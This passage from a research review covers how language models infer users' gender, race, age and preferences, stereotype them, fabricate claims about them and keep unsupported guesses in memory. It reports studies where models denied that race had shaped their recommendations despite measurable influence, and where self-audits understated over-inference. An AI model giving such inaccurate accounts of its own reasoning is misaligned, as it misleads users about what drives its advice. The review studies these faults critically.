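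When the same users talked about neutral items, the probes for these two models indicated the stated gender between 85% and 99.8% of the time. Stereotyped items therefore had a large effect, though for men and women the probes still indicated the stated gender more often than not. Stereotyped items also affected what Gemma's probes indicated about race. When users said they were Black and then mentioned items linked to Hispanic people, the probes indicated "Hispanic" 74% of the time and "Black" 24%. Items linked to White people had little effect. OLMo is harder to judge because its probes indicated the stated gender only 44% of the time even after neutral items.

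Users would seldom have noticed this, because the models almost never named the group that the items suggested when users asked directly about their own gender or race. The researchers also tested indirect prompts, such as asking for a story about the user's favorite hobby. For men with items linked to women, the share of Gemma's answers that referred only to a woman rose from 0.6% to 8.6%.

The effect on answers was sometimes larger when the user hadn't stated a group. After items linked to Hispanic people, 34% of Llama's answers to indirect questions about race mentioned only that group, compared with none after neutral items. In one conversation with items linked to Asian people, the user asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Llama had made up a heritage for the user, but the request depended on one, so a model that didn't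 ask had to guess.

Gemma's age probes, which the researchers had fitted only to greetings, evidently worked poorly on some longer conversations. After six requests about neutral items from users who hadn't stated their age, they indicated "child" every time. The results for contradictory items are more reliable, since the same probes gave the right gender when only the items were different. Even so, conversations about clothing design and conversations about women might produce similar activity in the model without the model having concluded anything about the user.

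In 2024, Yida Chen and co-authors reported that probes could identify the age, gender, education and socio-economic status of users in conversations with Llama 2 with 94% to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the task without a language model, using only counts of short word and letter sequences. These counts identified gender 92% of the time, compared with 94% for the probes, and did as well or nearly as well on the other attributes. The probes' high accuracy therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 had inferred these attributes, although it may have.

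Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the models' assumptions. They scaled the probe's weights for the user's stated group and added them to the model's activations in ten of the later layers. Afterward, the stated group was the most probable completion of the unfinished sentence in more than 77% of conversations for every group, and in every conversation for many groups. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers, which suggests that the probes had found something the models use. When the adjustment was too strong, the answer broke down into repetitions of the group's name.

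The same method failed for users who hadn't stated a group. Pushing the model toward "no information" generally made its indirect answers mention the stereotyped group even more often, so the correction helped only when the conversation already contained the right answer. Mentioning a user's identity more often isn't always an improvement either, since a man who asks for clothing design tips may not want advice about being a man.

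### Universities and neighborhoods

A wrong assumption matters most when it changes what the user is offered. For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent about 120,000 simulated requests to seven models, asking them to recommend universities in the United States or neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some users stated their race, for example with "keep in mind, I am Black". Others wrote in a dialect or mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers used government statistics to calculate what share of people at each recommended university or neighborhood were of the user's race.

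For Black, Hispanic and Asian users, an explicit statement raised this share sharply. Associated activities and interests raised it less, but consistently. Dialect had a minimal effect that was only occasionally significant, but it did change how the models described their suggestions. Users with the same transport needs heard more about subways and buses if they wrote in a dialect associated with Black speakers, bike lanes if it was associated with Hispanic speakers, and car access if it was associated with Asian speakers.

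Some of the shift may be reasonable, since a student of any race who volunteers in Black communities may be interested in studying at a historically Black college. But the model may instead be guessing the student's race and basing its recommendation on that guess, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. A model that treated its guess as further evidence would also be counting the volunteering twice.

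The researchers then had the users ask whether their race had influenced the recommendations. When users had only hinted at their race, at most 7.7% of the models' answers were yes. The table shows the average share of Black residents in neighborhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

| Model | Said race had an influence | Did not say so | User gave no sign of race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
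| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |

If the models' denials were accurate, the middle column would match the last one, but it is three to seven points higher. The figures in the "yes" column are much larger, so the models acknowledged the influence where it was greatest. This may not show self-knowledge, because most of those users had stated their race outright, and a model could answer yes simply because the statement was still in the prompt.

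White users received much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. Users who gave no sign of their race received suggestions for universities whose student bodies were, on average, more than three quarters White. Removing every cue would therefore remove the stereotypes but leave a default that suits some users better than others.

### Different cues for the same group

Many experiments use one kind of demographic cue and report the result as how the model treats a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of cue matters. They gave GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B a total of 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. The prompts signaled that the user was Black or White, and male or female, through a first name, an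 earlier conversation or an explicit label. For race, they also rewrote requests in African American Vernacular English. They chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender.

For each question, the researchers calculated how much a cue changed the model's answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes across questions. The average correlation was 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same racial group, and 0.98 between different racial groups for the same kind of cue. A name associated with Black people thus changed the answers in almost the same way as one associated with White people. Much of the effect probably came from adding any name, regardless of the race associated with it.

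The direction of the bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one cue favored Black users while another favored White users. The direction of the gender bias also varied by cue in eight of the nine. A test with a single cue would have given a different direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, and many of the differences were so close to zero that their direction could easily flip. But someone who tested only names might report that a model treats the groups alike when dialect would have shown a gap.

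Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues in seven models. They found significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons when the user stated their group, in 9 when the model saw real earlier conversations, and in only 1 when the developer's instructions contained a name. They also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, but these don't show that the cues have similar effects, because they compare the answers themselves and not how each cue changed them. A question about chest pain gets a different answer from a question about a mild cold whoever asks it, so the correlations would be high even if the cues had unrelated effects.

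Part of the explanation is that the model rarely infers a user's race from some cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the race of users whose cues signaled that they were Black, it answered "Black" 99.3% of the time for explicit labels, 9.7% for dialect, between 8.6% and 35.6% for names, and less than 2% for earlier conversations. Cues also carry information besides race, since dialect changes the grammar of a request and an earlier conversation adds length and a topic. OLMo never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its advice than in that of either other model, so it was responding to the wording without identifying the group.

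*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of indirect route in real conversations. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, was asked to infer seven facts about the people in one collection of conversations. For only two of these, gender and proficiency in English, did it do better than it would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers had turned off its reasoning mode, so it might do better with reasoning on. In two collections, they also added questions about pay to the end of each conversation and compared the salaries that three smaller models recommended. Where groups differed significantly, the two furthest apart differed by $342 on average, while individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000.

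The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. Users who had talked about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had talked about looking for a job got lower ones. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they were told to ask for slightly less. This can happen without any inference about age, so a probe for age might miss it.

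These results limit what the earlier experiments can show. In 2025, Neplenbroek and colleagues put six stereotyped items into each conversation, but few real users would fit a stereotype so consistently. Kantharuban and colleagues used three kinds of cue, which produced shifts in broadly the same direction but of different sizes. It is safer to conclude that a model suggests different neighborhoods when users state their race than that it treats Black users in a particular way.

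### Voices

A voice can suggest a speaker's age and gender even if the words don't. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested eight models that accept speech. In one task, the model heard a speaker and chose between a continuation that fitted a stereotype about the speaker's group and one that went against it. The prompt contained no instruction to consider age or gender. In another version, the prompt also stated the speaker's age or gender in writing. The table shows results for elderly speakers, where 50% in the last two columns means no lean toward or against the stereotype.

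| Model | Identified the voice as elderly | Stereotyped choice, voice only | Stereotyped choice, age stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% | 85.3% |
| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% | 75.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44.3% | 54.2% |

Voxtral usually failed to recognize elderly speakers from the voice alone, and its choices looked unbiased. When the prompt stated the age in writing, it chose the stereotype three quarters of the time. Qwen3-Omni could recognize an elderly voice, but it also made balanced choices until the prompt stated the age. Across all eight models, stating the age raised stereotyped choices by 20.1 percentage points for elderly speakers and 9.2 for young ones. Stating the gender raised them by 4.7 points for women and 3.4 for men. Because the models had to pick one of two options, these percentages may exaggerate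 a slight lean, as in the benchmark that set values against surface features.

Other tasks explicitly asked the models to use the speaker's voice. In one, the right choice for a man was a men's razor, and the wrong choice was an identical women's razor. On average, the models picked the right product for 66% of requests from women and 51% of requests from men, while random guessing would get 50%. Yet they could usually tell a man's voice from a woman's when asked, and all of them did well when the prompt stated the speaker's gender.

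The written label therefore improved the personalization users had asked for but also increased stereotyping. For gender, models that stereotyped less when they had only the voice also tended to personalize less. The pattern for age was weaker. This trade-off appeared in tests of eight current models with synthetic voices, but the tasks don't make it unavoidable, since a model could use a speaker's gender to choose a razor and ignore it when continuing a story about their job.

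### When a cue serves the user

Ambilduke and colleagues count adaptation to a person's group as personalization only if the person asks for it. The rule draws on Kantharuban and colleagues, who see harm in both using identity and ignoring it. If two people make the same request and get different neighborhood recommendations because of their race, the assistant may repeat the segregation that American housing policy once enforced. It may also infer their race incorrectly, since anyone can like Japanese films. But if it ignores identity, people who don't fit its default get worse service, and it may never suggest a historically Black college to a Black student who would like to attend one.

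Waiting for users to ask for tailored advice respects their wishes, but it can fail when they don't know that a fact about them matters. Weeber and colleagues give the example of extreme tiredness and nausea, which can be signs of a heart attack in many women. A woman with these symptoms is unlikely to ask for advice tailored to her sex, and an assistant that left it out would serve her badly. Her sex is directly relevant to the medical question. A train traveler's age may likewise determine whether they qualify for a rail discount, but it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a worse interest rate to avoid funding oil companies, and the assistant could simply ask.

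A request also doesn't show how much weight a model should give a person's group. When users stated their race, the neighborhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users were home to only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended were home to more than half. A user who wants their background considered may still have little in common with the few neighborhoods a model associates with it.

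Research on autism shows that people can disagree about whether models should adjust their advice for autistic users. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to questions about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks after a tiring day. All six models advised declining social invitations more often when users said they were autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 74.4% of the time, compared with 15.5% when users didn't say they were autistic.

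The researchers showed examples of such changes to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice affirming, and others found it infantilizing or worried that it would keep people from meeting their social needs. One objected that "it takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Another liked some of the nuances but said that nothing applies to every autistic person. The same answer could evidently suit one user and fail another, and an average over 345,000 answers would not show this difference.

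Most of the other experiments measured whether an answer changed, without surveying anyone. A consistent difference is enough to show a fault when the right answer doesn't depend on the user's group, as with the legal questions, but not when the answer is a matter of taste. Kantharuban and colleagues assessed the recommended universities by the racial makeup of their students, not by whether a particular applicant would have preferred them. The applicants were simulated and had no preferences about the racial makeup of a campus, so nobody can say whether the changed lists suited them less.

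## Audits of what models write and remember about users

When someone asks an assistant for a gift idea or a dating profile, the reply usually makes claims about that person. Researchers can check each claim against what the person said. This catches mistakes that an experiment with names or dialects would miss, because a model can invent details unrelated to the user's group.

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called MirageBench. It has 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as job, hobbies, diet and living situation. The models saw only three casual remarks from each user. Alex, for example, mentioned working as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, having an amazing time rock climbing last weekend, and having a cat that knocked over the morning coffee.

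Twelve models then answered six requests from each user. They wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chose a $100 birthday gift, described the user's home, and said what stresses the user most. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 143,616 claims about users in the replies and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example of a claim | What the user had said |
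| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | Repeats what the user said | Enjoys rock climbing | Went climbing and loved it |
| Reasonable | Takes one common-sense step | May be a night owl | Was still watching anime at 4 a.m. |
| Stereotyped | Relies on the user's group | Has a modern, functional apartment | Works as a software engineer |
| Fabricated | Has no basis | Wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | Climbs and has a cat |

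The over-inference rate is the share of claims that were fabricated or stereotyped. It averaged 41.6% across the models, with 31.1% of claims fabricated and 10.5% stereotyped, and ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3 8B. About a quarter of the claims repeated something the user had said.

One person labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers. The person and the judge agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference, and when they disagreed, the person was usually stricter. If the person's labeling pattern held for all the claims, the average over-inference rate would be about 46%.

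### Requests that invite invention

The rate depended more on the request than on the model.

| Request | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotyped | Reasonable | Grounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe my home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| What stresses me most | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
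| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 8B, the worst model overall, had a rate of 34.2% when choosing gifts, which is lower than the 52.5% Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, had when describing homes. The 41.6% average therefore depends heavily on which six requests the researchers picked.

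Some of those requests ask for a guess. Anyone who types "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like" knows the model has never seen the place. A model that stuck to Alex's three remarks could mention a cat and perhaps some climbing gear. The letter of recommendation is more worrying. When asked for a convincing one, models supplied achievements such as "demonstrated exceptional leadership", which an employer might believe.

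The scoring is also strict about what counts as evidence. The judge had instructions to ignore the request itself, so if a user asked for a weekend itinerary, it counted the claim that the user was planning a weekend trip as fabricated. Sun and colleagues defend this rule because a deployed assistant has no special access to what users intend, though they accept that it makes the fabrication rates for some requests an upper limit. But a request is something the user said, and an observer using Bayes' rule would treat a request for a dating profile as evidence that the user wants to meet someone.

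A claim also counts as over-inference if it happens to be true. This makes sense for a test of whether models go beyond their evidence, but it means that 41.6% isn't an error rate. Models described homes with "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants", which is probably true of many homes. Such a claim comes from a prior about people in general, so the user learns nothing about themselves from it, and it would do little harm unless the assistant saved it as a fact. Hedging doesn't change a claim's category either, so "Your apartment probably has a modern, functional design" still counts as a stereotype.

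Stereotyped claims are hard to tell from fabricated ones, and the judge and the human labeler disagreed about this distinction more than any other. After a user mentioned knitting, a rare parrot and improvising on the piano, one model wrote that the user spends time in coffee houses. The judge labeled this claim stereotyped, as a cliché about a type of person, but the human labeled it fabricated. Even so, applying the human's labels to all the claims would give about 34% fabricated and 12% stereotyped, so most of the over-inference came from something other than group stereotypes.

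Gift suggestions are the best guide to how an assistant behaves when it has relevant information about a person. A model that has read about Alex's climbing trip can suggest a chalk bag without inventing anything. Even so, over a quarter of the claims in the replies suggesting gifts went beyond the evidence.

### Users who don't fit the picture

The researchers divided the users into three groups of 50. Stereotypical users, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, fit common expectations. Counter-stereotypical users, such as Derek, a kindergarten teacher who has just knitted a scarf for his girlfriend and recently deadlifted 500 pounds, defy them. Neutral users don't clearly do either.

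The over-inference rate was 44.8% for stereotypical users, 43.9% for neutral ones and 37.0% for counter-stereotypical ones. All 12 models over-inferred at a higher rate for stereotypical users than for counter-stereotypical ones. About two-thirds of the gap came from stereotyped claims and the rest from fabricated ones.

The models never saw the full profiles, so the three remarks probably caused the difference. Knitting and a 500-pound deadlift together don't suggest any familiar type of person, so a model has less basis for guessing the rest. But the judge used the profiles to check whether claims were true, and they may have influenced some of its close decisions.

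A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean Derek gets better service. The comparison counts unsupported claims, whether or not they are false, and a guess based on the typical kindergarten teacher is more likely to be false about him. The rate for neutral users also shows that a model can over-infer even when the user isn't stereotypical.

### Models checking their own claims

An assistant could review its own claims before saving or acting on them. To test this, Sun and colleagues showed each model its reply again and had it sort its claims into the same four categories. The table's last column shows how well these audits distinguished a model's worse replies from its better ones. It gives the chance that the audit assigned a higher over-inference rate to a reply from the half the judge rated worse than to one from the better half. Guessing would score 50%.

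| Model | Over-inference, by the judge | Over-inference, by its own audit | Worse reply identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.7% | 13.0% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.4% | 40.8% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 20.1% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.6% | 33.0% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 44.5% | 45.4% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 58.2% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% | 76% |
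| GLM-5.1 | 40.2% | 49.6% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 46.4% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.6% | 49.0% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 41.6% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1% | 43.2% | 74% |

Models that admitted less over-inference tended to commit more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Of the twelve models, Qwen3 8B admitted the least over-inference and committed the most. But the evidence for a general pattern is weak. With only 12 models, several from the same companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. Without Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini, two older or smaller models, the correlation would be −0.33.

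The researchers suggest that models differ in how strictly they label their own claims. GPT-4o mini accepted most of its inferences as reasonable, while Kimi K2.5 rejected more of its claims than the judge did. If so, a model's self-reported rate would reflect its standards more than its behavior.

Self-audits worked better within a single model. Nine of the 12 models identified the worse reply at least 74% of the time, so a developer could have a model flag its own riskier replies for review. The measure ranks whole replies, so it doesn't show that models can pick out the particular claims they made up. Some of the success may also come from relying on the type of reply, since a description of a home contains more guesswork than a gift suggestion.

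Sun and colleagues also asked the models to list everything they could reasonably infer from the three remarks and explain their reasoning. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims incorrect. They contrast this with the 41.6% and conclude that models know which inferences are unwarranted but make them anyway. However, the first figure counts false claims, while the second counts unsupported ones, whether true or false. Models are probably more careful when asked outright for inferences, but these numbers can't show by how much.

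### Guesses that stay in memory

A guess about a user is more likely to do lasting harm if the assistant saves it, because later replies can treat it as something the user said. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, the 12 models kept notes on two users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. GLM-5.1 reached 121.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 104.5. GPT-5.4 nano ended with 15, about as many as it started with, because it replaced most of its notes every round.

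The five models whose notes grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries per round. The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. In round 2, GPT-5.5 noted that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept the note after round 7, when the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

Two users are too few to estimate how fast notes grow in general. The models also had instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some growth was certain. Some of the inferences may have been reasonable too, since the users revealed more about themselves each round. The lack of corrections is more informative than the growth, because the instructions allowed models to correct contradicted entries.

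Assistants in real use seem to store fewer unsupported guesses. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about real users. The notes came from 65 of the 80 people who donated their chat histories. GPT-4o compared each note with what the user had written and with earlier notes. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

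Some of the unsupported notes were probably accurate. For example, ChatGPT saved one user's name from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. The method may also have missed some bad guesses. It counted earlier notes as context, so a mistaken note could make a later one look well supported. This is the same double counting as with the "eco-conscious traveler" note.

The studies also differ on which inferences count as supported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o rated this weakly supported because the user never said so. But most people who ask for bands like Nirvana presumably like Nirvana, and the note might well have counted as a reasonable step under MirageBench's criteria. The user could also have been making a playlist for a friend. A note that recorded only the request would have left both possibilities open.

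About half of ChatGPT's notes described the user's state of mind. Of these, 73% recorded desires, which include preferences and goals, and 11% recorded beliefs, where the researchers put values. The notes therefore covered what people want much more than why they want it, which makes them a poor basis for advice on new subjects, as with the move from trains to banks.

Users seldom asked for these notes, and a user who doesn't know that a note exists has no reason to correct it. Dash and colleagues found that only 4% of the notes followed an explicit request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found a share of 4.6% among 7,051 notes about 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both studies searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed requests worded differently.

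A note that ChatGPT saves about a user can be accurate at first and misleading later. Zaman and Hoque describe ChatGPT turning passing complaints into lasting traits, for example by recording that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They give examples but don't count how often this happened. In their data, symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, which suggests that ChatGPT left most symptoms out. ChatGPT could make the same mistake with values. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight during a month without work may not care much about price a year later.

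Both audits cover an older memory system. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing the list of saved notes with a background process that draws on many conversations and updates what it has stored, according to Digital Applied (2026). Users can review and correct a summary of what it holds. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's figures, including a rise from 55.3% to 71.3% in how well ChatGPT follows users' preferences. A system could improve on that measure and still store wrong guesses, because it can follow a preference that it inferred incorrectly.

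### Acting, asking, confirming and hedging

An assistant doesn't have to be sure about a user in order to help. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied what it should do at different levels of certainty. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing has contradicted it. It is uncertain if the evidence is thin or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. The researchers distinguish five strategies:

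- acting on the preference
- asking for missing information
- confirming that the preference still holds
- hedging, which means offering options without settling on one
- recalibrating, which means openly dropping the old preference

Suppose the train traveler asks which bank to open an account with. An assistant that acts on its guess might say it recommends a bank that doesn't lend to oil companies because the user cares about the climate. The reply seems attentive, and a user who takes trains because they fear flying might accept a worse interest rate without noticing the assumption. Even if the assistant were right to be 77% confident after three train trips, it would wrongly attribute climate concern to 23 of every 100 such users.

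An assistant that checks might instead ask, "Do you care what the bank does with your money, or do you mainly want the best rate?" The user can answer in a few seconds, and the answer settles what matters for choosing a bank. This question works better than asking why the user takes trains, since someone who travels by train for comfort may still object to funding oil companies. A hedged reply could name the best bank of each kind and explain the difference, so the user could choose without giving reasons.

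To find out what people want, Dey and colleagues showed annotators 500 conversations in five languages and had them choose between replies that used different strategies. Annotators chose the reply that acted on a preference 90.4% of the time when the preference was established, but only 8.5% of the time when it was uncertain. In the uncertain cases, they mostly chose confirming (28.4%), asking (27.0%) or hedging (26.6%), and chose recalibrating much less often. The researchers treated the clearly popular strategies in each situation as acceptable. For revised preferences, these were all the strategies except acting on the old preference.

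They then tested eight models on about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation. The models either picked one of four prepared replies, two of which were acceptable, or wrote their own.

| | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People preferred acting on the preference | 90% | 9% | 6% |
| Models' own replies mainly acted on it | 83% | 59% | 52% |
| Models picked an acceptable reply | 90% | 82% | 84% |
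| Models wrote an acceptable reply | 83% | 37% | 48% |

Choosing a strategy at random would be acceptable 60% of the time for uncertain preferences and 80% for revised ones. The models did much worse because they kept acting on the preferences they already had. GPT-5.4 did best, with 62% and 68%. Many replies mixed strategies, such as making a recommendation and also asking a question. Even when replies got credit for any acceptable element, the average for uncertain preferences rose only to about 50%.

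The models could usually recognize a suitable reply, and they used the right strategy about 95% of the time when the researchers told them which one to use, but they had difficulty choosing one unprompted. Telling a model which preferences were established, uncertain or revised changed its results by less than one percentage point. Worked examples helped a little with uncertain and revised preferences but made models too hesitant about established ones. Probes could detect whether a preference was uncertain from the internal activity of four small models, but changing that activity had no significant effect on the strategy they chose. Some of the flight models also held information that their replies didn't depend on.

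Training helped more. Ordinary training that rewarded good replies raised the four small models' rate of acceptable replies from 48% to 55.5%. The rate rose to 65.5% when the researchers also rewarded internal activity that matched the strategies people preferred in each situation.

These conversations were synthetic, and the annotators were judging replies to somebody else. A person who wants a quick answer may have less patience for questions than someone reading a transcript. People also clearly disliked questions about things the user had already settled, so the results don't support asking all the time. The assistant has to know how good its evidence is, and models often misjudge this. One model's ranges for travelers' preferences had to be made 16 times wider to be useful, and a flight model trained on correct answers was more decisive than its accuracy justified.

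### What developers' rules say

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, covers wrong assumptions about users under the risk of pursuing the wrong goal (OpenAI, 2025). In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, a model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Recommending a green bank to the train traveler depends on such an assumption.

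An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from February 2025, told models to state their assumptions as well as ask about them, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Stating an assumption is useful even when the assistant doesn't ask anything. If the assistant says it chose a bank because it assumed the user cares about the climate, the user can object.

That rule was a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, context or a user's history can override a guideline without an explicit instruction. This spares people questions they have already answered, but a mistaken note in memory could also keep the model from asking the question that would have corrected it.

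According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI has separate rules under which ChatGPT should not remember short-lived facts, or sensitive ones such as health and religion, unless the user asks. GPT-4o classified 7% of the notes in their study as containing data in the special categories that European privacy law protects most strictly, most often health data. Rules about sensitive topics also don't address whether the evidence supports a note. A note such as "Cares about the climate" would break neither rule, even if the only evidence was three train tickets.

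Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors for Claude to weigh in reaching an overall judgment, rather than setting fixed rules. This lets Claude treat a gift suggestion differently from mortgage advice, but it gives auditors less to test against.

OpenAI said in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect the document, and GPT-5.4 still wrote an unsuitable reply to 38% of uncertain preferences in Dey and colleagues' tests. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated the Model Spec with clearer guidance on memory and personalization, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Both audits of ChatGPT's memory used conversations from before that update.
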